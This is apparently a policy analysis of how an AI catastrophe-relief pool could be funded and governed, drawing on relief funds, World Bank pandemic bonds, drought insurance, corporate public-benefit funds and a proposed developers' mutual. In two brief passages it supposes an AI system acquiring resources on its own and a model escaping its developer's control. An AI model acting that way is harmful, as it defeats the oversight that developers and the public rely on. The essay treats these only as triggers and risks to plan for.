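For research and preparedness grants, a catastrophe pool should copy the Global Fund and let its board fund only plans that reviewers find sound. The board would still choose among those plans, but it could not fund the others until the applicants fixed them. This would stop a powerful government from getting money for a bad project. Purely advisory review would be cheaper, but a board under political pressure could ignore it.

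The reviewers would need a deadline, since otherwise they could block a project by never finishing their review. If they missed the deadline, the board could appoint other reviewers.

### Letting contributors choose the research

Quadratic financing is a way to choose which safety research to fund without relying mainly on expert reviewers. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published the method in 2019. Trout suggests using it to spend some of the fees that AI developers would pay under his indemnity programme. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would contribute to the ones they liked, and the government would top up those contributions.

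The formula favours projects with several supporters. It takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the result. That gives the project's total budget, and the fund pays whatever the contributors have not. With amounts in millions of dollars:

| Contributions | Sum of the square roots | Project's budget | The fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers give $1 million each | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | $16 million | $12 million |
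| One developer gives $4 million | 2 | $4 million | Nothing |

Both projects attract $4 million from developers, but only the first gets a top-up.

The formula is meant to overcome free-riding. Suppose each dollar of research on a shared safety problem saves each of four developers 30 cents. Together they save $1.20, so the research is worth doing, but no developer would spend a dollar to save itself 30 cents. Once all four have given $1 million, the formula turns an extra dollar from any one of them into about four dollars of research. That research saves the contributing developer about $1.20, so it has a reason to give.

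Developers might also know better than a committee which research they need, and the method makes them back their opinions with money. Trout expects the projects to need little vetting.

But a few companies could easily exploit it. Suppose each of the four developers has an in-house project on which it would spend $4 million anyway. If each pays only for its own, the fund adds nothing. If they agree that each will put $1 million into all four projects, every developer still spends $4 million, but each project gets a budget of $16 million. The fund has to pay $48 million, even if no developer thinks the others' projects are any good.

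Trout acknowledges the danger of collusion and says the method would need basic defences against it. Four companies can collude far more easily than thousands of small donors can, and their collusion would be hard to prove because it looks the same as honest support for one another's research.

A developer could also pretend to be several contributors. If it split $4 million equally among ten affiliates, the formula would give its project $40 million, of which the fund would pay $36 million. This is easier to prevent, because the levy's collector must already know who the developers are. The fund could count each developer and its affiliates as one contributor.

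Even if everyone is honest, the method counts only the benefits to contributors. Developers therefore have little reason to support research that mainly protects other people, or that might show that one of their own models is too dangerous to sell. Such research needs funding that developers don't control.

A pool could still try quadratic financing with a small part of its research budget. Scientists could first reject product development that applicants labelled as safety work, and the fund could cap the top-up for each project. If it set aside $20 million and allowed at most $2 million per project, the four colluding developers could take $8 million instead of $48 million. Trout says the method needs more testing. A trial of this size would show whether developers' choices differed usefully from those of independent reviewers.

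### What scientists should control

Scientists should rank the hazards and publish their disagreements along with the ranking. If 30 experts put engineered pandemics first and 10 put AI first, the board should see both opinions instead of an average. The board could then spend some money on a danger that only a minority takes seriously, if the possible harm is large enough.

Experts should also vet research and preparedness grants and be able to block unsound ones. Where possible, different people should rank the risks and vet the grants, since an expert who ranks AI as the greatest danger and then approves AI grants could steer money to the same colleagues twice.

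After a disaster, scientists could certify whether the death count or the length of a power cut had passed the level that triggers relief. They would have to agree beforehand on which measurements to use and how quickly to report. A standing group of perhaps nine experts in different countries could work with five members if a computer or power failure cut off the rest. They should not be able to approve money for smaller disasters, because every government whose disaster fell just short of the trigger would then press them to do so.

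A trustee and a professional secretariat should invest the reserve, audit recipients and send payments. Scientists can advise on how large a disaster might be, but governments should decide how much of its cost the levy covers and how to divide the money between countries. A government that disagreed with the division could then argue with the other governments about it, without having to attack the scientists' estimates.

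## Should a disaster-relief body run the fund?

Once experts have certified a disaster, someone has to use the pool's money to deliver food, fuel and medical care, perhaps in places without working banks or passable roads. Relief agencies already do this. They have staff and volunteers in most countries, established suppliers, and working relations with governments that might delay a newcomer's entry. A new fund would need years to build such a network. In 2025 the Red Cross paid for relief in Syria, Iraq, Iran and Lebanon, often where other international organisations had cut back.

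### How relief funds release money

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) runs the Disaster Response Emergency Fund, which pays national societies such as the Jamaica Red Cross. In 2025 the fund allocated 77.4 million Swiss francs (CHF), or roughly $95 million, to 170 operations, according to IFRC (2026). The money usually moves like this:

1. The national society assesses the damage and sends a request with a plan and a budget.
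2. IFRC staff review the request. They took 4.9 days on average to approve one in 2025.
3. The society and the IFRC sign a funding agreement, which took 14 days on average, and the IFRC transfers the money.
4. The society does the work and reports on it.

On average, approval came 10.6 days after the event that prompted the request, so about half of that delay occurred before the IFRC received the request. The IFRC can send small sums much faster. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica, the IFRC reviewed and approved a request for CHF 80,000 and sent the money within 24 hours.

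The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is larger than the Red Cross fund. It had allocated $435 million in 2025 by 9 December, according to CERF's *UN calls for stepped-up commitments to global emergency fund* (2025). UN agencies in the affected country agree on what they need, the UN's senior official there sends the request, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads the UN's humanitarian work, approves it. For a sudden disaster, that can happen within hours. CERF normally pays only UN agencies, so a local charity has to wait for an agency to pass money on, whereas the Red Cross fund sent 78.5 percent of its money directly to national societies.

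Both funds are quick largely because officials approve grants without calling a board meeting. The council that advises the Red Cross fund met twice in 2025, while the fund made 200 allocations. The loss and damage fund's board, by contrast, took 52 days to set money aside for Nepal.

The Red Cross fund's fast payouts lead to late reporting. In Africa, national societies' spending reports were on average 220 days late in 2025, down from 350. The fund now lowers the maximum grant for societies with overdue reports, which is a sensible penalty because it doesn't stop relief altogether.

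Both funds also depend on donations. Global Issues' *UN seeks $1 billion for ‘first-responder fund’ in emergencies* (2025) reports that CERF has allocated nearly $10 billion since 2006, but donors had pledged only a little over $300 million for 2026. The World Health Organization's own emergency fund released nearly $30 million in 2025 but received $10.6 million, according to WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies*. A levy that raised $1.5 billion a year could easily fill these gaps. But the relief agencies would spend the money on the emergencies they face now, such as floods, which accounted for 29 percent of the Red Cross fund's spending in 2025. Founders who wanted a reserve for a global catastrophe would have to keep it in a separate account.

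The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which helped compile the list of 302 hazards, helps governments record their losses, plan for disasters and carry out the Sendai Framework, a 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk. It coordinates and advises, so it could help a pool decide which countries are badly prepared, but it does not pay for relief and has no network for distributing aid.

### Acting before the harm

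Relief agencies do most of their work after harm has begun, though they increasingly act on forecasts. In the Red Cross system, a national society writes a protocol that sets a forecast level, such as a predicted river height, and lists what the society will do when a forecast reaches it. A Red Cross committee reviews the protocol in advance, so nobody has to debate the plan during the emergency. Across all agencies, such plans went into action 146 times in 2025 and released almost $120 million for 9.6 million people, or about $12.50 per person, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

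This approach has limits even for weather. The Red Cross fund has approved more protocols each year, but only eight went into action in 2025. That number has hardly changed in four years, and IFRC is still studying why. There is no equivalent of a weather forecast for AI. Evacuating a valley also reduces the harm from a flood without preventing it, whereas preventing an AI disaster would mean finding faults in the models. Relief agencies employ doctors, logisticians and water engineers, few of whom could judge the work of finding those faults.

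Even with the right staff, a relief agency would find it hard to protect a prevention budget. When the agency needs $20 million this week to respond to a cholera outbreak, a research grant that might produce results in ten years looks easy to postpone.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Relief money that depends on donors may arrive too late, as it did when Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014. The World Bank responded in 2016 with the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was meant to get money to the world's poorest countries during large outbreaks. Donors funded its cash window, from which a steering body could make grants at its discretion. Its insurance window used investors' money and paid out only if an outbreak met conditions set in a contract.

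In 2017 the Bank sold investors $320 million of catastrophe bonds, which paid them regularly for three years but would cost them some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions. Insurers promised another $105 million through swaps, contracts with similar conditions. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) describes two classes:

| | Bonds | Swaps | Diseases covered | Share payable for a coronavirus |
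|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | $225 million | $50 million | New flu viruses and coronaviruses | 16.67% |
| Class B | $95 million | $55 million | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever and Crimean-Congo fever | 100% |

The $425 million total was therefore never available for any one disease. The window could pay at most $195.84 million for a coronavirus, with $45.84 million from Class A and all $150 million of Class B.

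The donors paid the premiums. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the campaign group Global Health Advocates that the insurance cost $39 million a year and had an expected payout of $20 million a year. Paying nearly two dollars for each dollar of expected payout is not unusual for catastrophe cover, because investors want a reward for risking a total loss. Such cover can still be worthwhile if it pays out when no other money would arrive.

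### Why the bonds did not pay for Ebola in Congo

The first serious test was the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. The insurance would have paid $45 million once there were 250 confirmed deaths, provided that at least 20 people had died in a second country. By July 2019 about 1,700 people had died in Congo, but only a few in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing.

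Michael Bennett of the World Bank told Reuters journalist Strohecker that the Bank had designed the bonds for outbreaks that cross borders. Investor Andre Rzym of Man AHL defended this cross-border rule as protection against inappropriate use of the money, according to BusinessLIVE's *Complex triggering mechanism of ‘Ebola bonds’ slows ability to stem outbreak* (2019). Such a rule is poorly suited to a fund meant to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, because it withholds the money while the disease is still in one country and cheapest to contain, though it keeps insurance for large events separate from ordinary health spending.

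Delay can make a response far more expensive. The Center for Global Development notes that in the 2014 epidemic, the World Health Organization's estimate of the cost of an effective response rose from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The two-country rule also relied on confirmed deaths, which countries with few laboratories tend to undercount.

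The cash window did pay $50 million for this outbreak, after $11.4 million for a smaller one in 2018, because its steering body could assess the situation and decide whether to pay.

### The coronavirus payout

China reported the new coronavirus on 31 December 2019. The insurance window could pay only after the outbreak had lasted 12 weeks and killed at least 250 people in the countries the Bank was counting, with at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Cases in those countries also had to be growing exponentially, which took a further two weeks of data to confirm. In mid-April, the modelling company AIR Worldwide reported that the outbreak met every condition. On 27 April, 118 days after China's report, the steering body divided the $195.84 million among 64 countries. Each received between $1 million and $15 million, and all the transfers had gone out by 30 September.

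In the Bank's defence, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62 percent of the world's total, when the outbreak met the conditions, so for many of them the money came fairly early in their epidemics. But Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so it was clear well before April that a severe crisis was spreading. The facility also could not pay for preparedness or help a country before its first cases, when border checks and protective equipment might have done the most good.

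Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the insurance returned more than it cost them. That is little evidence of whether it was a good purchase, just as a house fire doesn't show that the owner got a fair price on the policy. Only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions, according to *Consider inequality*, an article on the effects of the coronavirus epidemic.

Critics disagree about why the conditions were so strict. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, blames the need to attract investors, who prefer bonds that seldom pay out. Meenan, who works at the Centre for Disaster Protection, doubts that investors asked for the growth condition, since it made the bonds harder for them to understand. He notes that it also lowered the premium by making a payout less likely. Donors therefore had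 their own reason to accept it, and the managers of a levy pool would face the same temptation if they wanted cheap cover. Meenan adds that the insurance might easily have paid nothing for the coronavirus if the pattern of new cases had been slightly different.

The Bank let the insurance expire in July 2020 and closed the whole facility on 30 April 2021. It had been planning a second version but dropped the plan after criticism of the slow payout. It gave no official reason for closing the facility, but Tacheva and colleagues think the most plausible one is the failure to pay promptly for Ebola and the coronavirus. The Devex opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued that the Bank should have improved the experiment instead of abandoning it. Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*, would rather spend the money on disease surveillance and laboratories, and cites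 World Bank estimates of a 25 to 88 percent annual return on basic public and animal health systems. A separate World Bank facility, the Pandemic Fund, now pays for preparedness.

### A drought that the model missed

The pandemic bonds had a parametric trigger, which depends on measured quantities rather than proof of individual losses. Such a trigger can also fail for drought, a much more familiar danger. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, insures governments against drought. Malawi paid it about $5 million for up to $30 million of cover in the 2015/16 growing season. Satellites recorded the rainfall, and a computer model estimated how much the shortage would damage the maize crop and how many people would go hungry as a result. The policy paid only if that number was high enough.

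The model's estimate was 20,000 people in need, while Malawi's own assessment committee counted 6.5 million, according to The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*. The insurer found that the model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety. That season's rain had come at a particularly bad time for the faster maize. With the assumption corrected, the insurer agreed to pay $8.1 million, Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated* reports. That was about $1.25 for each person in need.

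Malawi declared an emergency in April 2016, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. In November, African Risk Capacity had yet to approve the government's plan for spending the insurance money. ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience* blames defects in the model, the data and the process. The insurer deserves some credit for reopening the case, since it owed nothing under the original calculation. But if both sides have to renegotiate a trigger after the event, it no longer provides the speed and certainty that justify having one.

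Basis risk is the gap between what an insurance trigger measures and what people lose. *Sharing Risks or Proliferating Uncertainties?* (Johnson, 2020) uses Malawi and Congo to argue that insurance can add to uncertainty when contracts fail to pay. Experience can narrow the gap. Malawi later bought cover designed region by region, which paid at least $14.2 million after the country's driest season since 1981, according to Artemis' *Malawi to receive parametric drought insurance payout from ARC*. It received $11.2 million after another drought in 2024, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024). Droughts happen often enough for insurers to correct their models, but a pool for AI catastrophes might never get the chance to correct its trigger after a first failure.

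### What could trigger a payment after an AI disaster?

AI Frontiers proposes that frontier developers sell catastrophe bonds similar to the World Bank's. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would demand an annual return of 10 to 14 percent, five to seven times the expected loss. At that price, five developers paying $10 million a year each could together buy $350 million to $500 million of cover.

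A pool that collected $1.5 billion a year would raise $500 million in four months, so bonds of that size would add little after the pool's first year. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. Cover on that scale would be more useful, but at the same rates it would cost $300–700 million a year, up to nearly half of the levy.

The trigger would be harder to design than one for drought. AI Frontiers suggests several triggers, but each has at least one of three problems: people may dispute whether AI caused the disaster, the harm may build up slowly, or someone may manipulate the measurement.

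A court award is the most reliable evidence of who caused what. It would also come years too late to feed anyone.

A bond triggered by a technical event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, could release money before anyone was hurt. But the developer would probably hold the only complete records, and it might hide the event to protect its reputation, or exaggerate it if the bond would pay its own costs. The trigger would also miss a disaster in which a model followed a criminal's instructions, because nothing unusual would have happened inside the developer's systems. Letting each developer define its own trigger would make these problems worse, unless investors could recognise a weak definition and charge more for it.

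Using total AI-related losses across the industry removes the need to decide which company was responsible. But someone still has to decide which losses AI caused, and adding up claims takes months. If the total counted only insured losses, a disaster in a poor country might add little to it.

AI Frontiers also suggests combining triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling later releases it. This could work for compensation but not for relief, because the money would still be in escrow during the weeks when people needed it.

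A better trigger for relief would be based on the amount of harm, with the cause established later. It could use a measure such as person-days without electricity. Two million people without power for ten days and 20 million without it for one day both come to 20 million person-days. If the pool released $5 for each person-day above 10 million, it would pay $50 million in either case. A sliding scale like this also avoids the sharp cut-off in the pandemic bonds, under which 19 deaths in a second country had the same effect as none. Governments could exaggerate a power cut, so the pool should check their reports against satellite images of lights at night and data from telephone networks.

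Such a trigger would sometimes release money after a storm or a war, and developers would object. The pool could limit the first payment and release more only after experts certify that AI probably contributed.

It would still miss slow harm. If faulty software caused slightly wrong drug doses in thousands of hospitals for two years, many people might die without any daily figure jumping. The Red Cross fund's insurance suggests a partial answer. It provides extra money in years of exceptional demand, and gave the fund access to CHF 14.4 million when it first paid out in 2024, according to IFRC's *Disaster Response Emergency Fund annual plan*. A catastrophe pool could likewise release more money when relief agencies' approved spending on a disaster passed a set total, however long that took. Auditors would have to check that the agencies weren't overspending to reach that total.

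No single measure is reliable enough to be the only basis for payment. The pool should have to pay when a disaster meets a trigger, but it should also be free to pay when one doesn't. In Congo, a discretionary fund paid out for a deadly outbreak that the insurance contract excluded.

### A response window

Relief agencies could do a good job of running a separate response window. If the pool held a $5 billion relief reserve, its board could let one senior relief official commit up to $50 million to any disaster that appeared likely to become a global catastrophe, and require a public explanation within a month. Ten mistaken grants would use up a tenth of the reserve, a tolerable loss in exchange for speed. The official could cite the cap when governments demanded more. Larger sums would require the trigger or the experts' certificate.

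The window should pay through both existing networks. The Red Cross can reach local volunteers quickly, but its fund is built for small grants. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, which killed more than 5,000 people, the fund provided CHF 2 million to start a larger appeal. At its average grant size of about CHF 353,000, spending $5 billion would take more than 10,000 grants. UN agencies and national governments are better placed to handle large sums, though $5 billion would be more than 11 times what CERF allocated over most of 2025.

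The pool should give relief agencies grants rather than loans. The Red Cross fund used to lend money to large emergency appeals, to be repaid from later donations. Too few appeals repaid the loans, and the fund switched to grants in 2025.

Relief agencies could also manage the preparedness work closest to their own, such as stockpiles, radios and volunteer training. They should not award grants for AI safety research or other technical prevention. They also should not decide compensation claims, which need lawyers and assessors.

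## Should the companies that pay run the fund?

Relief agencies employ few people who can judge AI safety research. Many of the people who can judge it work for the developers that would pay the levy. Some developers have begun to set aside far more money than a one percent levy would collect, but so far they have kept control of it. Before copying these arrangements, the founders of a catastrophe pool should ask who appoints the people in charge, who can remove them, and whether the company can take its money back.

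### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a few weeks before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced a fund that would start with 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) allows but does not require the board to add another 2 percent for every 50 percent that the company's value rises above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who suffer as AI changes the labour market. These purposes could include a grant to a relief agency, but they concern sharing the gains from AI more than surviving a disaster.

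Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline, whether the fund's stake would have a ceiling, who could receive money or when. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that the company promised to explain the fund's governance in the coming months and to publish a report on its progress.

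Anthropic issued 846,840,960 shares to the fund, just under 5 percent of the total, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The board can first add shares when the price reaches about $124.50, which is 50 percent above the sale price of $83, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At $83 a share, the fund's stake was worth about $70 billion. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's revenue would have raised $330 million in the first nine months of 2026. The levy would recur every year, but selling a twentieth of the stake each year at that price would still give the fund $3.5 billion a year to spend.

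However, Anthropic has not yet given anything away by issuing these shares, because it wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. The owner of such a company can normally replace its managers or dissolve it, unless a binding agreement prevents this. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving. *From Carnegie to Claude*, in The New Indian Express, explains that a nonprofit foundation would have had to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told the newspaper that with this form "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

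If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could probably claim whatever cash the fund held, because the fund is one of the company's assets. The company would have many creditors, since its long-term purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion. Money for disaster victims would be safer with a trustee that the company doesn't own.

For now, Anthropic's directors are ultimately in charge of the fund. According to the company's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. Its trustees should have no financial stake in the company. The seven founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on the other directors. Each public share carries a vote, but public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) therefore exaggerates slightly when it says they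 will have "zero voice" in running the company.

The trust is a stronger check than most corporate funds have. But its trustees would be unlikely to dismiss directors over one badly chosen grant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Relief agencies, governments and possible victims have no vote.

### The OpenAI Foundation

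At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls the company instead of the company owning the fund. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It held a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

OpenAI announced at the time that the foundation would start by committing $25 billion to two causes, health and "AI resilience". Resilience here means protecting services such as hospitals, power grids and banks from harm that AI might cause, which is close to what a catastrophe pool would pay for. The one percent levy in the earlier example would take almost 17 years to raise $25 billion. But OpenAI did not divide the sum between the two causes or set a date for spending it, so nobody can yet count on any particular amount for resilience.

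The foundation's money is harder to take back than Anthropic's. American charities have to keep their assets in charitable use, and a state attorney general can sue if the directors hand those assets to a business. The law does less about conflicts of interest. At the restructuring, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Such a director might vote on both a grant to study how ChatGPT fails and a plan to sell more of it.

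### An insurer that the developers own

Rajiv Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose a mutual insurer that would make AI developers share their losses. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage the risks of frontier AI, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. Developers would put their own money at risk in the insurer, which would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research.

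Suppose four developers each put in $2 billion, and one then causes $4 billion of insured harm. The mutual pays the victims and has half its capital left, so each of the other three loses $1 billion. They would want their engineers to find out what happened. They could then tighten the standard, charge the careless member more or refuse to cover it again.

Funds run by their contributors have worked elsewhere. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752 that spread methods of fire prevention and encouraged people to build in brick. Oxford Law Blogs notes that many of the largest American law firms insure one another through mutuals even though they compete for clients. The closest precedent is nuclear power, where American operators responded to Three Mile Island by creating an institute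 that sends engineers from other plants to help inspect each reactor. The industry's mutual insurer takes the results into account.

The members of a mutual elect its board and can replace it. They can't withdraw their capital freely, because regulators require an insurer to keep enough to meet its claims. This makes a mutual a better place to hold the money than a subsidiary. But a mutual pays only what its members owe, so it would not help the victims of a developer that never joined, or feed people while courts decided who was at fault.

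It would also be small. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The mutual in the example could pay 8 percent of that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore lists a developers' mutual alongside catastrophe bonds and government backstops as possible ways to cover such a loss. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) would have an industry-run pool absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe and federally backed reinsurance cover the extreme ones. This division fits what developers could realistically pay.

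All three people behind the mutual proposal work in AI insurance. Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, and Dattani co-founded AIUC, according to Reinsurance News. Trout is a research fellow there, as he discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. PYMNTS reports that some people in the insurance industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The three may still be right that developers need a mutual, but they would gain if developers had to buy insurance and pass audits, since AIUC's business depends on both.

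Developers would also be setting standards for themselves. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to the institute that American car insurers fund to rate how safe cars are. Its ratings stay honest because the insurers lose money when the ratings are wrong. But those insurers don't make cars, whereas the owners of an AI mutual would make the models it rated. A standard that delayed everyone's next model would reduce every owner's sales. The prospect of sharing the losses from a catastrophe might not outweigh that, especially if the owners thought a catastrophe unlikely.

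### Would competition law allow a mutual?

American law lets competitors insure together. Under the Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986, companies with similar liabilities can form their own insurer. Where states regulate the "business of insurance", the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts it from most federal competition law.

But the exemption is narrow and might not cover the most useful parts of the plan. In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. The Supreme Court decided that this peer review was not the business of insurance. A court might treat developers' reviews of one another's incidents the same way. The developers would then have to defend the reviews under ordinary competition law, which would not necessarily forbid them.

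Setting standards carries more risk. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic tubing out of the code. The Supreme Court held that competition law applied to this. If a government required developers to have insurance, established developers could similarly shut out a new competitor by writing a standard it couldn't meet. An agreement to hold back new models would be riskier still, even if the motive was safety.

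Joint research is legally safer. American law requires courts to consider its benefits, and limits damages if the companies have notified the government. In the European Union, an exemption for insurance pools ended in 2017, so developers would have to assess for themselves whether their agreement was legal.

A mutual would probably be lawful in the United States if it shared losses, paid for research and published standards any developer could meet. Any measure that slowed down all its members would be much safer legally if it had a government's authority or the kind of exemption Friedman suggests for shared liability.

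### Putting the public in charge

Developers themselves have suggested public funds. OpenAI proposed one that would give every citizen a "stake in AI-driven economic growth", and Anthropic has suggested national wealth funds that own part of the AI industry. Senator Sanders cites both ideas in support of his much more drastic bill, which would make companies give up half their shares, but a company can support a public stake without supporting that requirement.

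Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, according to its summary, seven commissioners would control those shares. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One would represent labour, and others would represent or be expert in AI safety, privacy, public safety and the management of large funds. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares, so they could try to block a company's decision as well as spend its money.

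The companies could not take the shares back, but Congress could change the fund's purpose. The summary also sets no conditions for removing a commissioner. That is a serious omission, because in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions that Congress had designed to be independent of the president.

Public owners would also have a conflict of interest. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, partly as direct payments of more than $1,000 to each American. If the commissioners blocked a dangerous model and AI shares fell by 10 percent, the yearly payout would drop by $35 billion, about $100 a person. The bill would require the commissioners to promote public safety, but voters would notice the smaller payment and might never learn what the decision had prevented.

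The bill is not meant to pay for catastrophes, and only Americans would receive its benefits. Even so, one percent of its yearly payout would be $3.5 billion, more than twice what the one percent levy in the earlier example would raise. A catastrophe pool should also copy the bill's ban on using the fund to bail out AI companies, because a fund that owns shares in a failing developer has a motive to rescue it with money meant for victims.

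Elon Musk, who runs Anthropic's rival xAI, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". Dividing Anthropic's 5 percent among everyone in the world would give each person less than $9 and leave nothing for a catastrophic-risk pool.

### Shares that fall when people need the money

A developer can easily contribute shares, since it can issue them without spending cash it needs for computing, but they are a poor way to save for an AI disaster. The table shows what Anthropic's fund would be worth at various share prices if it sold nothing, assuming that the company has about 17 billion shares and that the board adds the full 2 percent after each successive rise of 50 percent.

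| Share price | The fund's stake | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $186.75 | 9% | $285 billion |
| $124.50 | 7% | $148 billion |
| $83 (the sale price) | 5% | $70 billion |
| $41.50 | 5% | $35 billion |
| $8.30 | 5% | $7 billion |

The board can add shares when the company does well, but the rule provides no top-up after a crash. A fund meant to share the gains from AI can reasonably work this way, but a catastrophe pool would need that top-up. Even without a disaster, swings in AI companies' values make some people doubt how much money will reach charities, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

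Selling early would solve most of this, but a fund that the company controls may be slow to do it. Large sales can push the price down, and investors may take them as a sign that the company has lost confidence. American law also generally forbids a company to sell its own shares while it knows something important that investors don't. If Anthropic's engineers discovered that a model had escaped their control, this rule would stop the fund from selling even though it had a strong reason to.

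A schedule fixed in advance avoids that problem. If the fund had to sell a fifth of its original shares every year, it would raise about $14 billion a year at $83 a share and hold none after five years. An independent trustee should carry out the sales so that the company can't postpone them in the hope of a better price.

The founders of a pool could also fix contributions in dollars and let developers pay in cash or shares. A company that owed $1 billion would hand over about 12 million shares at $83, or 120 million if the price had fallen to $8.30. Its other shareholders, rather than the pool, would then bear the loss from the lower price. This arrangement fails only if the shares become worthless or nobody will buy them.

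### What developers should decide

Developers can act quickly when they control the money. Anthropic's fund held shares within weeks of the announcement, whereas the Sanders bill would first have to pass Congress. Developers also seem far more willing to give when they keep control. Anthropic put $70 billion of shares into its own fund, while the Cali Fund, which companies don't control, received $10,588 in its first two years. The two cases differ in many other ways, but control probably explains some of the gap.

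That is a good reason to let companies run their own voluntary funds, but it applies only weakly to a catastrophe pool, because a compulsory levy doesn't depend on their willingness to pay. If companies ran the pool, governments would be giving up control in return for money the companies already owed.

Expertise is a better argument for letting the companies run the fund, but it applies to only part of the fund's work. Engineers at a frontier developer may know which safety problems are urgent and which research proposals are hopeless, but they know much less about distributing food or deciding who is a victim. Wolfolds makes a similar point about payments to workers, where the hard part may be working out whom AI has affected.

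Even on research, developers would have the same conflict of interest as under quadratic financing, because they would have little reason to pay for a study that could stop them selling a model. They wouldn't need to reject the study openly, since researchers would soon learn what developers preferred to fund. "Nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is," Wolfolds warns. UA.News reports that much of the money Anthropic's employees give away will probably go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. If so, a pool could leave some popular safety research to these donors and spend more on relief, preparedness and studies that developers would rather not see.

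The conflict of interest becomes sharper after a disaster. BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for victims of its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg handled the claims. Victims got money much faster than they would have through lawsuits. But BP was paying Feinberg, and in 2011 a federal judge ordered the company to stop describing him as neutral or completely independent of it. Victims need to know whom the person making an offer represents before they decide whether to accept it and give up the right to sue.

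Developers should advise on technical research, and they can run a mutual insurer for their own liabilities if they want one. They should not choose who receives relief or compensation from the pool, or be able to reduce their levy by paying into funds they control. If a developer that owes $400 million gives $100 million in cash to an independent trustee and can never recover it, the collector could reasonably lower the bill to $300 million. If the developer puts the same sum into its own subsidiary, it should still owe $400 million.

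## Who should sit on the board, and what keeps it honest?

A developer that cannot take its money back will want to know who decides how the pool spends it, and so will the people the pool is supposed to protect. No existing council is an obvious choice. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, mapped the treaties and organisations that deal with each danger and found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to them. The founders would have to build a board from groups with different claims to a seat:

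- The developers' home states can collect the levy and enforce it in their courts. They also want their own companies to stay ahead, which is a reason to keep the levy low.
- States exposed to the harm could lose power or hospital services to a failure they did nothing to cause, and they receive little of the profit. They would also be the main applicants for money.
- The payers provide the money and know the technology, but some of the research the pool should fund could cost them sales.
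- Scientists can tell the board which plans are sound. They have no special authority to divide money between countries.
- Civil society groups can speak for people whose governments ignore them. It is often unclear who chose these groups, and many depend on grants.

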